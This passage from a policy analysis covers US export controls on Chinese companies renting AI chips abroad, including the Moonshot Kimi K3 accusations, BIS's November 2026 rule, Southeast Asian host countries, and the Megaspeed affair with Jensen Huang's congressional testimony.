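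The proposal is weakest on how to correct mistakes. When a California employer hires an outside firm to write an investigative report on someone, state law requires the employer to tell the person, get written consent and offer a copy. A counterintelligence specialist told the Senate that this can prevent foreign-influence checks, because candidates should not see such an assessment. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government keep the sensitive material and give laboratories only a recommendation, building on a presidential memorandum of June 2026 that offers AI companies help with vetting. Congress could also override the state law for certain jobs. Either change would help the laboratory, but a researcher whom the government had confused with somebody else might never find out why they didn't get the job.

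### False alarms and missed risks

How well these checks work depends on their error rates, for which there seem to be no public figures. In a hypothetical example, officials consider 10,000 researchers, ten of whom would pass technology to a foreign military. The first policy is to check each researcher individually, which detects 90% of the real risks and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. The second adds a human reviewer, who re-examines everyone flagged, recognises 90% of the real risks among them and clears 90% of the harmless people. The third excludes one nationality, which accounts for 3,000 of the researchers and eight of the ten real risks.

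| Hypothetical policy | Real risks caught | Real risks missed | Harmless people flagged or excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vetting | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Individual check | 9 | 1 | About 500 |
| Individual check, then human review | About 8 | About 2 | About 50 |
| Exclusion of one nationality | 8 | 2 | 2,992 |

About 98% of the people flagged by the individual check are harmless, because the group contains 9,990 harmless researchers and only ten dangerous ones. Even a small error rate among the 9,990 produces far more names than a high success rate among the ten. Human review removes most of the false alarms only if the reviewer has better information than the check used. A reviewer who reads the same wrong database entry will repeat the mistake, and one who has cleared 50 harmless people in a row may stop reading carefully.

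On these figures, excluding a nationality stops fewer spies than the individual check and turns away more harmless people. That result depends on the assumed 90%, and a background check is likely to miss a trained spy with a well-prepared history. If the check caught only three of the ten spies, exclusion would stop more of them, but it would also turn away nearly 3,000 harmless people. Supporters of exclusion therefore have a coherent argument if they believe that vetting rarely detects spies and that one theft would be disastrous.

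The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. If each flag leads to a two-hour interview, 500 false alarms take about 1,000 hours, or half a year's work for one official. If each leads to a refusal, 500 people wrongly lose a job or a grant. The Federation of American Scientists says that a rejected applicant still has the idea, and that a rare unscrupulous one may offer it to a hostile government. This is a guess about motives, but it is a fair objection to treating refusal as the safe choice.

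Khawam and Schnabel's tiers reduce the number of people who face the strictest check. If 300 of the 10,000 could copy secret weights, checking only those 300 at the same error rate would produce about 15 false alarms. This would probably miss most of the ten people who pose a real risk, but those it missed would be in jobs where they could do less damage.

### Checks on the workload

Cloud companies charge customers for the chips and hours they use, so they already have most of the records they need to measure a workload. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that ordinary billing practices let a provider monitor and limit each customer's computing. The operator first calculates the total, and BIS sees it if the operator applies for a licence or comes under investigation. The calculation is easy, but its accuracy depends on the customer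 check, because an operator that does not know two tenants have the same parent company will count them separately.

A job's purpose is harder to establish than its size. Training usually keeps chips busy for weeks, while a chatbot's load rises and falls with its users. But in the later stage of Beam's training, most of the chips only generated attempts, much the same work as running a chatbot. An operator that has to tell an exempt recommender system from a language model may therefore need to see the customer's code or take the customer's word. Many customers, including banks and hospitals with no connection to China, would object to an inspection.

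The 2024 proposal would have required cloud companies to report transactions that could result in a foreign customer training a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks, according to Gibson Dunn's *US Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024). The companies would have had to judge what a model might be able to do before it was trained.

AI laboratories can see more because they own the models. Khawam and Schnabel recommend that laboratories record staff prompts to internal models and the responses. A traditional log of who opened which file would not show controlled information that a model produced on request. Recorded prompts and responses are most useful after something has gone wrong, because a large laboratory produces far more text than its security staff can read.

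Transfers of weights also leave a trace, but it is ambiguous because a file of about a terabyte leaving a data centre might hold a model like Beam, a dataset or a routine backup. In the *AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS told cloud companies to treat training certain advanced models for many foreign customers as a red flag, because of the weights' "digital nature". Morrison Foerster notes that BIS has since abolished the control category for weights.

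A Chinese customer that trains a model on licensed H200s rented from a cloud company in China may need BIS's permission to pass on the weights, but one that rents chips in Johor faces no equivalent condition in the November rule. BIS could add such a condition to the licences that existing data centres must obtain by February 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* suggested early in 2026 that the H200 conditions indicated what the government might want from future exports, and Morgan Lewis found that the government was already imposing similar customer checks case by case in other countries.

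## Why governments see a security risk, and how good the evidence is

American officials want these checks because they think Chinese access to computing abroad threatens national security. They make four claims: that rented chips speed up China's best AI models, that those models help the Chinese military, that researchers abroad take know-how home, and that renting gets around the limits on buying chips. A government could reasonably accept one of these and doubt another. The evidence is strongest for the last claim, while the military claim depends on the longest chain of assumptions.

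### Moonshot and the Kimi K3 accusation

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights and one of the largest ever offered for public download, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Moonshot said that only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were more capable overall. Technology shares fell sharply after the release.

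On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote on X that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably to train its models. He also accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable by training K3 on that model's answers. Kratsios published no evidence, and Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* (2026).

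The law treats the two parts of the chip accusation differently. Moonshot would have needed a licence to buy the servers, but in July 2026 a Chinese company could generally rent the same chips in Thailand without one. Kratsios wrote only that Moonshot had "likely" used the chips for training, and did not say it had trained K3 in Thailand.

Journalists have since published two other accounts of K3's chips. Bloomberg reported that Moonshot trained the model on 20,000 Nvidia chips from the cloud business of Alibaba, one of Moonshot's largest investors. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, The Information reported that Moonshot used Blackwell chips belonging to two Chinese companies. Neither company had enough chips, so Moonshot had to connect eight-chip servers across several data centres.

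| Account | Chips | Location | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kratsios | GB300s | Thailand, for the chips Moonshot "accessed" | Renting abroad, and possibly an illegal purchase |
| Bloomberg, in The Next Web | 20,000 Nvidia chips. Several sources say H200s, which Alibaba denies | Unclear | Renting from a Chinese company, possibly abroad |
| The Information, in Tom's Hardware | Blackwells | Data centres of two Chinese companies | Use of chips that the US bars Chinese companies from buying |

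All three could be partly true, since a developer runs many experiments before and after the main training run. The Next Web reports that a person familiar with Moonshot confirmed the company could access Blackwells through Southeast Asia, but did not say whether it rented or bought them. The Alibaba chips were part of a separate arrangement.

Those 20,000 chips might have been enough to train K3 without any computing in Thailand. If they were H200s, which calculate as fast as H100s, they could have repeated the pretraining of Reflection's Beam model in about 15 days. K3 has between five and six times as many weights as Beam. If pretraining it took proportionally more computing, the same cluster would have needed about three months. K3 is therefore good evidence that Chinese developers can still obtain large numbers of Nvidia chips, though not that they need to go abroad for them.

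Distillation is another possible explanation for K3's quality. Chow (2026) reports in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that AI researchers disagreed about whether Moonshot had enough time for it. Fable was available for about three days in June before Anthropic switched it off, and for 15 days in July before K3 came out. That is too short to build a model of K3's size from scratch, but it may have been enough to improve a nearly finished one. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that other researchers stressed the lack of evidence and pointed to K3's own technical innovations.

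A spokesperson for the Chinese Ministry of Commerce replied on 27 July, calling the accusations baseless and "a classic case of hegemonic behavior" (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The spokesperson cited the short interval between the American and Chinese releases and said that American companies also distil Chinese models. Li (2026) reports in *Kimi K3 under fire, part 2* that Chinese officials and state media saw the affair as part of a wider effort to contain China's open models.

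The ministry had a fair point about evidence, since the White House had made a serious accusation in a social-media post. But the ministry's statement dealt with distillation and the threat of sanctions, and did not mention the chips in Thailand.

### The BIS review of August 2026

In the week of Kratsios's post, a BIS spokesperson told The Information that the bureau was formally investigating whether Chinese companies such as Moonshot were gaining access to advanced American chips. An administration official said talks about adding Moonshot to the Entity List were preliminary.

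Bloomberg reported on the review in more detail on 7 August. According to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), BIS's enforcement staff were drawing up two lists of countries. One covered countries with black markets that move restricted chips into China. The other covered countries where Chinese companies use the chips remotely, an unusual subject for an enforcement office because the practice was legal.

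Stanciuc writes that Kratsios had not coordinated his post with the Commerce Department. The department had also shelved a draft rule to limit chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand, and Trump had approved sales of the H200 to China. A critic could fairly ask how dangerous the administration thought rented chips were if it allowed direct sales of powerful ones. Its defenders could answer that the H200 is a generation older than the Blackwells at issue in Thailand, and that K3 had changed officials' minds about how quickly Chinese developers were catching up.

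Analysts told CTV News that the threat of sanctions could also wreck efforts to start AI safety talks between the two governments, just as more powerful models were raising concerns about serious security breaches.

### What Chinese companies expect to lose

Chinese companies' own statements are stronger evidence that computing abroad speeds up their work than the K3 accusation is. On 18 November 2026, two days after BIS announced its new rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China". He said it would probably affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models (ABC News, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, 2026). Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the next day that the company might scale back its long-term data-centre target (Kok, Yew and Ng, *China’s AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs*, 2026).

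Moonshot expects a larger effect. It has released a major model about every six months, but people familiar with the company said the gap could grow to a year or more if it lost all access to computing abroad (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). In that case, its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwells in Indonesia and is looking for chips to rent in Europe. BIS's requirement for large Chinese customers also applies in Europe, so a data centre there might need a licence.

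A rough calculation shows why Moonshot is more exposed than most. Sigrid Wang, an analyst at Hutong Research, estimates that data centres abroad supply about 30% of Chinese companies' AI computing. If development time depended only on computing, losing that 30% would stretch a six-month cycle to about eight and a half months. For the cycle to double, Moonshot would have to lose about half its computing. That is plausible because it prefers foreign providers and owns few chips, whereas Alibaba and Tencent have large data centres in China. Development time also depends on staff, data and ideas, so these figures are only a guide.

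Companies have reasons to exaggerate or play down such effects. A listed company protects itself by warning investors early, and a developer that is behind schedule may want to blame Washington. The causes of a delay can also be hard to separate. Z.AI, a Beijing developer also known as Zhipu, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation had partly caused the delay, and that the new chip rule could push the release into 2027.

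Still, Chinese companies have little reason to say publicly that an American restriction works, so their statements make it likely that renting chips abroad saves them months. Whether the delays happen will become clearer in 2027.

### Models that Chinese developers trained at home

DeepSeek, which reportedly trained at home on stockpiled chips, is the usual counterexample. It trained its V3 model of December 2024 on the H800, a weakened version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek put the cost of the final pretraining run at $5.576 million, or about 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 each. Allen pointed out to Congress in *Written Testimony* that this figure left out hundreds of earlier experiments and all the training that followed. Even so, V3 showed that a company could come close to the frontier without renting abroad.

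DeepSeek's later work is a weaker counterexample. According to Chiacu at Reuters, a senior American official said in February 2026 that the company had trained its latest model on Nvidia's most advanced chip. If so, DeepSeek still relied on restricted American hardware, even though it didn't lease computing abroad.

A clearer example is the delivery company Meituan, which said it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, entirely on Chinese-made chips, according to Fortune (2026). That is the company's own account, and the number of weights alone does not show how capable a model is or how long it took to train. A researcher at a large Chinese technology company told The Information that training a frontier model on domestic chips was difficult or impossible, because the chips were one or two generations behind Nvidia's and buyers had to wait months for them.

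DeepSeek and Meituan show that losing access to computing abroad would not stop Chinese companies from building large models. Such access could still speed them up, since a company that succeeds at home may be slower than it would have been with more chips.

### From a rented chip to the Chinese military

The military claim requires more steps. A company has to train a model on rented chips, the military has to obtain that model, and the model has to be better than what the military could get elsewhere. American officials and journalists have reported many links between Chinese AI companies and the military, but these links do not show that the companies used rented chips on the military's behalf.

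| Company | Reported military link | Company's response | Reported computing abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.AI | BIS put it on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise the military through AI research | Said the decision had no factual basis | Probably some, since a source expects the November rule to delay its next model |
| Tencent | The Defense Department listed it as a "Chinese military company" in January 2025 | Called the listing a mistake | 15,000 B200 chips in Japan |
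| Alibaba | The Financial Times reported a White House memo in November 2025 that accused it of helping military operations against American targets | Called the claims nonsense | Trains models in Southeast Asia |
| DeepSeek | An American official told Reuters in June 2025 that it supported military and intelligence operations and appeared more than 150 times in procurement records | Did not respond to Reuters | The official said it had sought access in Southeast Asia, but not whether it succeeded |

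Z.AI is probably the most troubling case for defenders of renting. BIS had named the company as a threat, yet the expected delay to GLM-5.5 suggests that it was still counting on foreign computing almost two years later. If so, the controls had a serious gap, but this would not show that GLM-5.5 had a military purpose.

Some links are much more distant. Inspur, a blacklisted company, part-owns the parent of INF Tech's chip supplier and may have profited from the sale, but that would not be evidence of what INF Tech did with the chips.

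A company's absence from the Entity List does not prove much either. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a panel from several American agencies approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The list therefore reflects diplomacy as well as evidence. Officials may also have intelligence they cannot publish, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a case is weak or rests on secret evidence.

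There is better evidence that the military uses commercial models. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the state arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek's technology. Reuters also found a dozen military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Public tenders are a small and possibly unrepresentative sample. Still, they mostly mentioned DeepSeek, which reportedly trained its models in China, rather than Alibaba, which trained in Southeast Asia.

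The Chinese military can use a model whose weights are public, whether or not the developer wants it to. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers with ties to the Chinese army had built ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence work, from an early version of Meta's Llama. Meta, an American company, had made the weights public under a licence that forbade military use. The army can download Moonshot's Kimi K3 in the same way. If computing abroad improves Chinese open models, the military gets a better free model, as does everyone else. The security benefit of restricting that computing is the difference between the improved model and the best alternative available for download.

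A military laboratory could also rent chips abroad through a front company. This would suit unclassified work such as simulating airflow over a wing. It would be an odd choice for secret projects, because the laboratory would have to send its data to a foreign company's servers, perhaps in a country with close ties to the United States. For smaller projects, the laboratory may not need to rent at all. CSET's *Silicon Twist* (2022) identified 97 AI chips in Chinese military purchasing records, nearly all American designs.

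A government can argue for acting without direct proof because proof may come too late. The same language model can answer customer complaints and summarise intercepted messages, and a foreign observer cannot see the second use. This is a reasonable argument for denying computing to organisations with documented military work, but a much weaker one for treating every Chinese start-up as a military supplier.

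### What researchers take home

A researcher who has helped run a large training job learns things that published papers often leave out, such as how to divide a model among thousands of chips and which experiments waste time. Recorded Future (2025), a company that sells intelligence on security threats, is almost certain that China will keep using both economic espionage and recruitment of talent from abroad to advance its AI.

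In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied more than a thousand confidential files about Google's AI chips and the software that runs its data centres while secretly working with technology companies in China. The case supports strict controls on who can read such files, but not limits on computing time, because ordinary users of Google's cloud never see the designs Ding stole.

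Researchers legally take far more know-how across borders in the course of ordinary careers. Yang Zhilin earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and did research at Google and Meta before founding Moonshot in Beijing. The United States helped train a rival, but it also gained his published research, which other developers used.

But experience abroad is not essential. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent*, traced the careers of more than 200 researchers who had written DeepSeek's papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter had at some point been affiliated with an American institution. That is still a substantial share, and the study could not measure how much those researchers had learned in the United States or taught their colleagues.

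Chinese engineers can also learn to run large clusters without leaving home, since an engineer who manages a cluster in Johor remotely from Beijing gains much the same experience as a colleague who moves there. Engineers gain skills from working around chip shortages too. If The Information is right, Moonshot's engineers had to learn to train across several data centres because no single one had enough chips. One expert told DW that American chip limits had forced Chinese laboratories to be "more creative and efficient".

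The risk from know-how is therefore real, but it depends mainly on what people see and whom they work with. A visiting scholar who works beside engineers at a leading laboratory may learn a great deal without using any chips, while one who has a login but no colleagues learns little more than they could by using a rented server.

### Whether renting defeats the limits on buying

A company that rents a chip gets the same calculations from it as a company that buys one, and can take the finished model home. Renting may also be far cheaper for a single project. The Business Times reports an index price of $7.19 an hour for one of Nvidia's B300 chips in late November 2026. At that rate, repeating Beam's pretraining would cost about $23 million. Buying the same number of chips, at the price Indosat paid for INF Tech's cluster, would cost more than $260 million. A developer would also have to pay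 for experiments and later training, but a start-up can raise the money for a lease more easily than for a cluster.

Before BIS announced the November rule, the Institute for Progress projected that Chinese companies' computing abroad would grow from the equivalent of about one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. The 2026 figure is higher than the roughly 640,000 implied by ChinaTalk's estimate, but within that estimate's range. The institute also projected that the share of China's AI computing located abroad would rise from 23% in 2026 to about a third by the end of 2027. If these figures use the same definitions, data centres abroad would have provided more than 40% of the growth in China's AI computing during 2027.

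This is the best-supported part of the security argument. A limit on purchases cannot hold down total computing for long when so much of the growth falls outside it. But the limit still had some effect despite renting. By the same estimates, more than two-thirds of China's computing was still inside the country in 2026, where Chinese companies had to rely on older chips, smuggled ones or domestic substitutes.

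### The case for renting rather than selling

Some defenders of renting accept that chips matter to security but argue that leasing them is safer than selling them. A chip sold to a company in Shanghai may work for years, and Washington cannot get it back. A chip rented in Johor stays in a building that inspectors can visit, and its owner records how long each customer uses it and can close the account the same day. On this view, renting gives the United States information about how the chips are used and a credible threat to cut off access, which it would not have after a sale.

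BIS's November rule is evidence for this argument. Tencent warned of delays two days after BIS announced the rule, and by late November Moonshot had reportedly dropped its Indonesian deal. BIS could not have disrupted a Chinese company's use of chips already installed in its own data center in the same way.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, closing an account stops the next training run, but the customer keeps the weights it has already downloaded and whatever its engineers have learned. Second, the owner of the chips knows how many a customer uses, but may not know who the customer is, as the Malaysian hard-drive case showed, and normally does not have to send its records to the US government. Renting is safer than selling the same chips to China, but not safer than refusing both. A government willing to permit some access should prefer leases with verified customers. The US government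 did almost the reverse in 2026 by approving H200 sales to China and then restricting large leases elsewhere.

Another argument is that Chinese customers help to pay for the next generation of American chips. If Blackwells supplied the growth that the Institute for Progress projected for 2027, the servers would cost roughly $25 billion to $40 billion at the price Indosat paid. But the suppliers lose that money only if nobody else wants the chips. The index price of renting a B300 fell by 7% between the end of October and 24 November. Such a small fall suggests that other customers will take most of the capacity, although existing Chinese leases can run until February and the effect on prices will be clearer once they end.

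Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that in the longer term, shutting China out pushes it to build its own chips and software. The Next Web notes that Z.AI already has a data centre that runs only on Chinese chips. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) expect the new limits to hurt Chinese developers in the short term but give Beijing more reason to develop advanced chips. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) says American policy rests on assumptions that might fail, including that controls will throttle Chinese chipmaking.

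Huang has a financial interest in this argument because he sells chips, but the effect he describes is real. Moonshot plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training, which it might not be planning if its Indonesian deal had gone ahead. A chipmaker with customers like Moonshot gets revenue, test results and better software.

For now, though, Chinese chipmakers are short of factory capacity rather than demand, so more orders cannot quickly produce more chips. Kok and colleagues report that SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, is working at 98% of capacity and that DeepSeek faces a wait of more than a year for the latest domestic chips. Beijing also promotes domestic chips whatever Washington does. It withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong, even though the US government had allowed sales of that chip. Denying China rented chips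 probably does speed up its chipmaking, but that takes several years, whereas China loses the computing as soon as a lease ends.

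## Political risk for host countries, companies and researchers

When the US government restricts a Chinese customer's lease in Johor, the Malaysian operator loses a tenant, its bank may lose a loan, and the engineers who run the customer's jobs may lose the work that lets them live in Singapore. Some of these losses come directly from the rules. Others occur because suppliers and lenders are unsure exactly what the rules forbid, so they avoid anything that might be prohibited.

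### What the host countries gained

Malaysia probably has the most at stake. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) puts data-centre and cloud investment at RM123.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

These figures overstate what the country keeps. Much of the money spent on an AI data centre goes on servers, whose chips come from foreign companies. Aolani's planned $2.5 billion cluster for ByteDance would have counted as a very large investment in Malaysia, but most of the money would have gone to Nvidia and its suppliers. The host country earns money from construction, land, electricity and tax, and gains fairly few permanent jobs. It also takes on a long-term risk, because if a tenant on a seven-year lease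 leaves after one year, the power station or data hall built for it remains.

Thailand depends on Chinese customers to a similar degree. Garcia Herrero estimates that more than 45% of data-centre capacity in both countries has links to China. The White House has also made an unproven accusation that Moonshot used GB300 chips in Thailand, so investors considering a site there have to allow for the possibility that Washington will act on it.

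Singapore's gains come more from company registrations and contracts than from data centers. Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, 72% more than a year earlier, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026). That figure includes some of Nvidia's sales to Taiwan and China, and very few of the chips billed to Singapore stay there. Singapore therefore has less to lose than Malaysia if data centers sit empty, but more to lose if foreign governments start treating a Singapore address as a warning sign.

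### How Malaysia and Singapore responded

Malaysia's first response to the November rule was cooperative. On 18 November, two days after BIS announced the rule, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said data-centre operators should comply. According to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026), he also said the government was asking Washington for clarification and looking into alleged re-exports of chips. The government would notify 117 approved data-centre projects once the United States officially communicated its requirements.

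By 1 December the government had become more critical. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He said Malaysia had concerns about the restrictions but had to consider the American companies that invest in its semiconductor industry.

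Anwar's distinction will not maintain the supply of chips, because the American licence requirement applies to whoever exports or transfers a chip, whatever the Malaysian government thinks of the buyer. Malaysia can decide only how far its own officials will help enforce the rule. A Chinese-backed data centre could therefore remain welcome in Johor and still be unable to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips.

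Johari also told parliament on the same day that Malaysian authorities were struggling to enforce the rule because they lacked proper records of who was buying the chips, and he asked the United States for the importers' names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). The request is reasonable, because exporters know where they send their chips and BIS receives the licence applications, while a Malaysian inspector may see only a building full of servers. But the list would solve only part of the problem, because it would name the company that bought the servers and not the tenants who log in to them.

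On 12 November, four days before BIS announced the rule, Singapore set out its general policy. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), the government said it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. But it expects companies to take these controls into account and does not condone using a connection with Singapore to evade them by fraud or dishonesty.

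In practice, Singapore prosecutes fraud but leaves enforcement of American export controls to the United States. Between February 2025 and July 2026, it charged four people and four companies with offences that included fraud by false representation in the purchase of servers, which can carry up to 20 years in prison. A Singapore cloud company that rented chips to Alibaba with truthful paperwork would not have committed that kind of fraud, even if the lease lacked an American licence. This policy lets Singapore tell Beijing that it does not enforce American controls and tell Washington that it prosecutes people who deceive suppliers.

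### Nvidia's halt and the search for other tenants

In late November, Dell and Supermicro, which build servers around Nvidia's chips, told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would not let their orders ship, according to a Financial Times report cited by TechSpot. The newspaper's sources said Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply with the new rule. Nvidia declined to comment, and it is not clear whether the halt is temporary. BIS now requires a licence for these four countries and for Brazil, which is not among those reported to be affected by the halt.

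The halt goes further than the rule, which requires a licence for these shipments but does not ban them. Nvidia has its own reasons to be cautious. One shipment to the wrong customer could bring a penalty and another hearing in Congress, while a delayed shipment costs little if a buyer elsewhere will take the chips. The halt hurts customers such as a Malaysian bank that has no Chinese connection but whose servers are delayed anyway.

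Cloud companies with Chinese tenants face a more urgent problem because they need licences by 17 February. An executive at one of them told the Financial Times that there was "no guidance on execution" and that nobody knew how to apply. A project can also fail before BIS considers its application if lenders withdraw. According to two of the newspaper's sources, bankers who had agreed to finance Aolani's project for ByteDance have stopped issuing credit worth about $500 million, a fifth of the planned cost of the chips.

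An operator that loses its Chinese tenants needs Western ones to replace them. American cloud companies are the most attractive, because chips for companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the country licence if the supplier reports the shipment. These companies could also bring their own servers to a data hall whose owner provides only space, power and cooling.

Finding enough replacement customers will be hard. ByteDance reportedly accounts for nearly 70% of DayOne's business. If DayOne lost all of that, it would have to more than triple its sales to other customers to replace it. Bridge Data Centres, which also relies on ByteDance, would be approaching the same customers. Demand for the chips remains strong, but an American customer may be able to rent them in Texas without Johor's complications.

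### The Megaspeed affair

Much of the political anger behind the scrutiny of these companies comes from the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company whose main customer was Alibaba. Its former chief executive, Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, is not related to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in late 2024. In February 2025 Singapore's police and customs service opened a separate investigation into it and several other companies. The Ministry of Home Affairs said no foreign government had requested Singapore's investigation. The police suspected that the companies had made false declarations when they bought servers. They also wanted to know whether someone had sent the servers to another country after they went through Singapore to Malaysia.

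American investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the next month, according to *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026). Alice Huang was present when BIS inspected Megaspeed on 24 June, and Singapore first learned from the inspection that the Americans were interested in her. The Singapore police interviewed her that day and impounded her passport, because she did not live in Singapore. Megaspeed says she left the company that August (ABC News, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025*, 2026).

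The police needed records from abroad to find out where the servers had gone, including records from Supermicro, the American company that had supplied servers. Supermicro gave them limited cooperation. Singapore asked the US authorities for help in July 2025 and several times from September, and says it has still received little. Malaysia made a similar complaint in December 2026. The United States is pressing both governments to police the trade, but Americans hold most of the records.

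In February 2026 the Singapore police concluded that they lacked enough evidence to establish that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations, but found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning, returned her passport and barred her from coming back. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues.

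The case became a scandal on 29 October 2026, when the New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies believed Alice Huang was passing information to Beijing. According to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), the newspaper also reported that surveillance of her during the smuggling investigation had revealed a close relationship with Jensen Huang. The Chinese embassy called the allegations groundless smears. Reuters could not verify the claim that she worked for Chinese intelligence.

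On 8 November Jensen Huang acknowledged the relationship, and Nvidia opened an investigation. The company said it had no reason to believe he had compromised national security or its own secrets. He resigned on 12 November. Eleven days later the board unanimously reinstated him (Xinhua, *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director*, 2026). Nvidia's chair had said only days before that the board did not intend to bring him back (Nolan, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*, 2026).

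The board said senior US officials had given it confidence that Jensen Huang's return posed no national security risk. That assurance deserves some weight, since those officials may have seen the intelligence. But *Congress Presses Ahead with Nvidia National Security Investigations* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that President Trump had personally intervened to get Huang reinstated, so the officials worked for a president who had already backed his return.

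#### The inquiries in Congress

On the day Jensen Huang resigned, the chairmen of three House committees sent a second request for him, Nvidia's general counsel and the head of BIS to appear before them (Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026)). Huang agreed after House Republicans threatened a subpoena, according to CBS News' *Ex-Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang agrees to testify* (2026).

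House members questioned Jensen Huang in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December. Brian Mast, who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that the testimony showed "willful blindness" to national security risks (CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* (2026)).

Two days later, Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that he said he believed that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China and that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. When Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out computing, Huang replied that their users were "not my customers" and that identifying them was a real problem. Nvidia has developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help locate its chips,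 but he conceded that not every customer or country would accept it. Knowing a chip's location would also not reveal who is renting it.

The committee has authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. The inquiries now cover his department, which writes the chip rules, as well as the company that sells the chips.

Public discussion of the affair often runs several separate claims together:

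| Claim | Who makes or investigated it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed diverted restricted chips to China | The US Commerce and Justice Departments suspect it | Unproven. The Justice Department leads a criminal investigation, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing |
| Alice Huang committed an offence over server declarations | Singapore police investigated | The police found insufficient evidence |
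| Alice Huang gave the police inaccurate information | Singapore police | The police concluded that she did so knowingly, and warned and barred her |
| Alice Huang passed information to Beijing | US intelligence agencies, according to the New York Times | No public proof. China denies it, and Singapore did not investigate her for espionage |
| Jensen Huang or Nvidia broke the law | Members of Congress are examining their conduct | A Justice Department official told Newsweek it had no evidence of wrongdoing by either |

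Megaspeed said in December 2025 that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had confirmed there was no evidence of illegal activity, and it still stands by that statement. The US government evidently disagrees. In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice Departments promised to bring "the full extent of the law" against Megaspeed for any crimes that may have occurred. This threat does not show how strong their evidence is.

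Singapore business filings reviewed by Reuters show that a subsidiary of Alibaba financed Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company linked to Megaspeed. Such financing can be lawful. Jensen Huang told the Senate that Nvidia was still investigating Megaspeed's affiliates, including some it had learned about from recent news reports. If Nvidia could not identify all of them about 18 months after it stopped selling to Megaspeed, small data centres that have to establish who is behind a tenant will often fail too.

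### How the scandal spread to other companies

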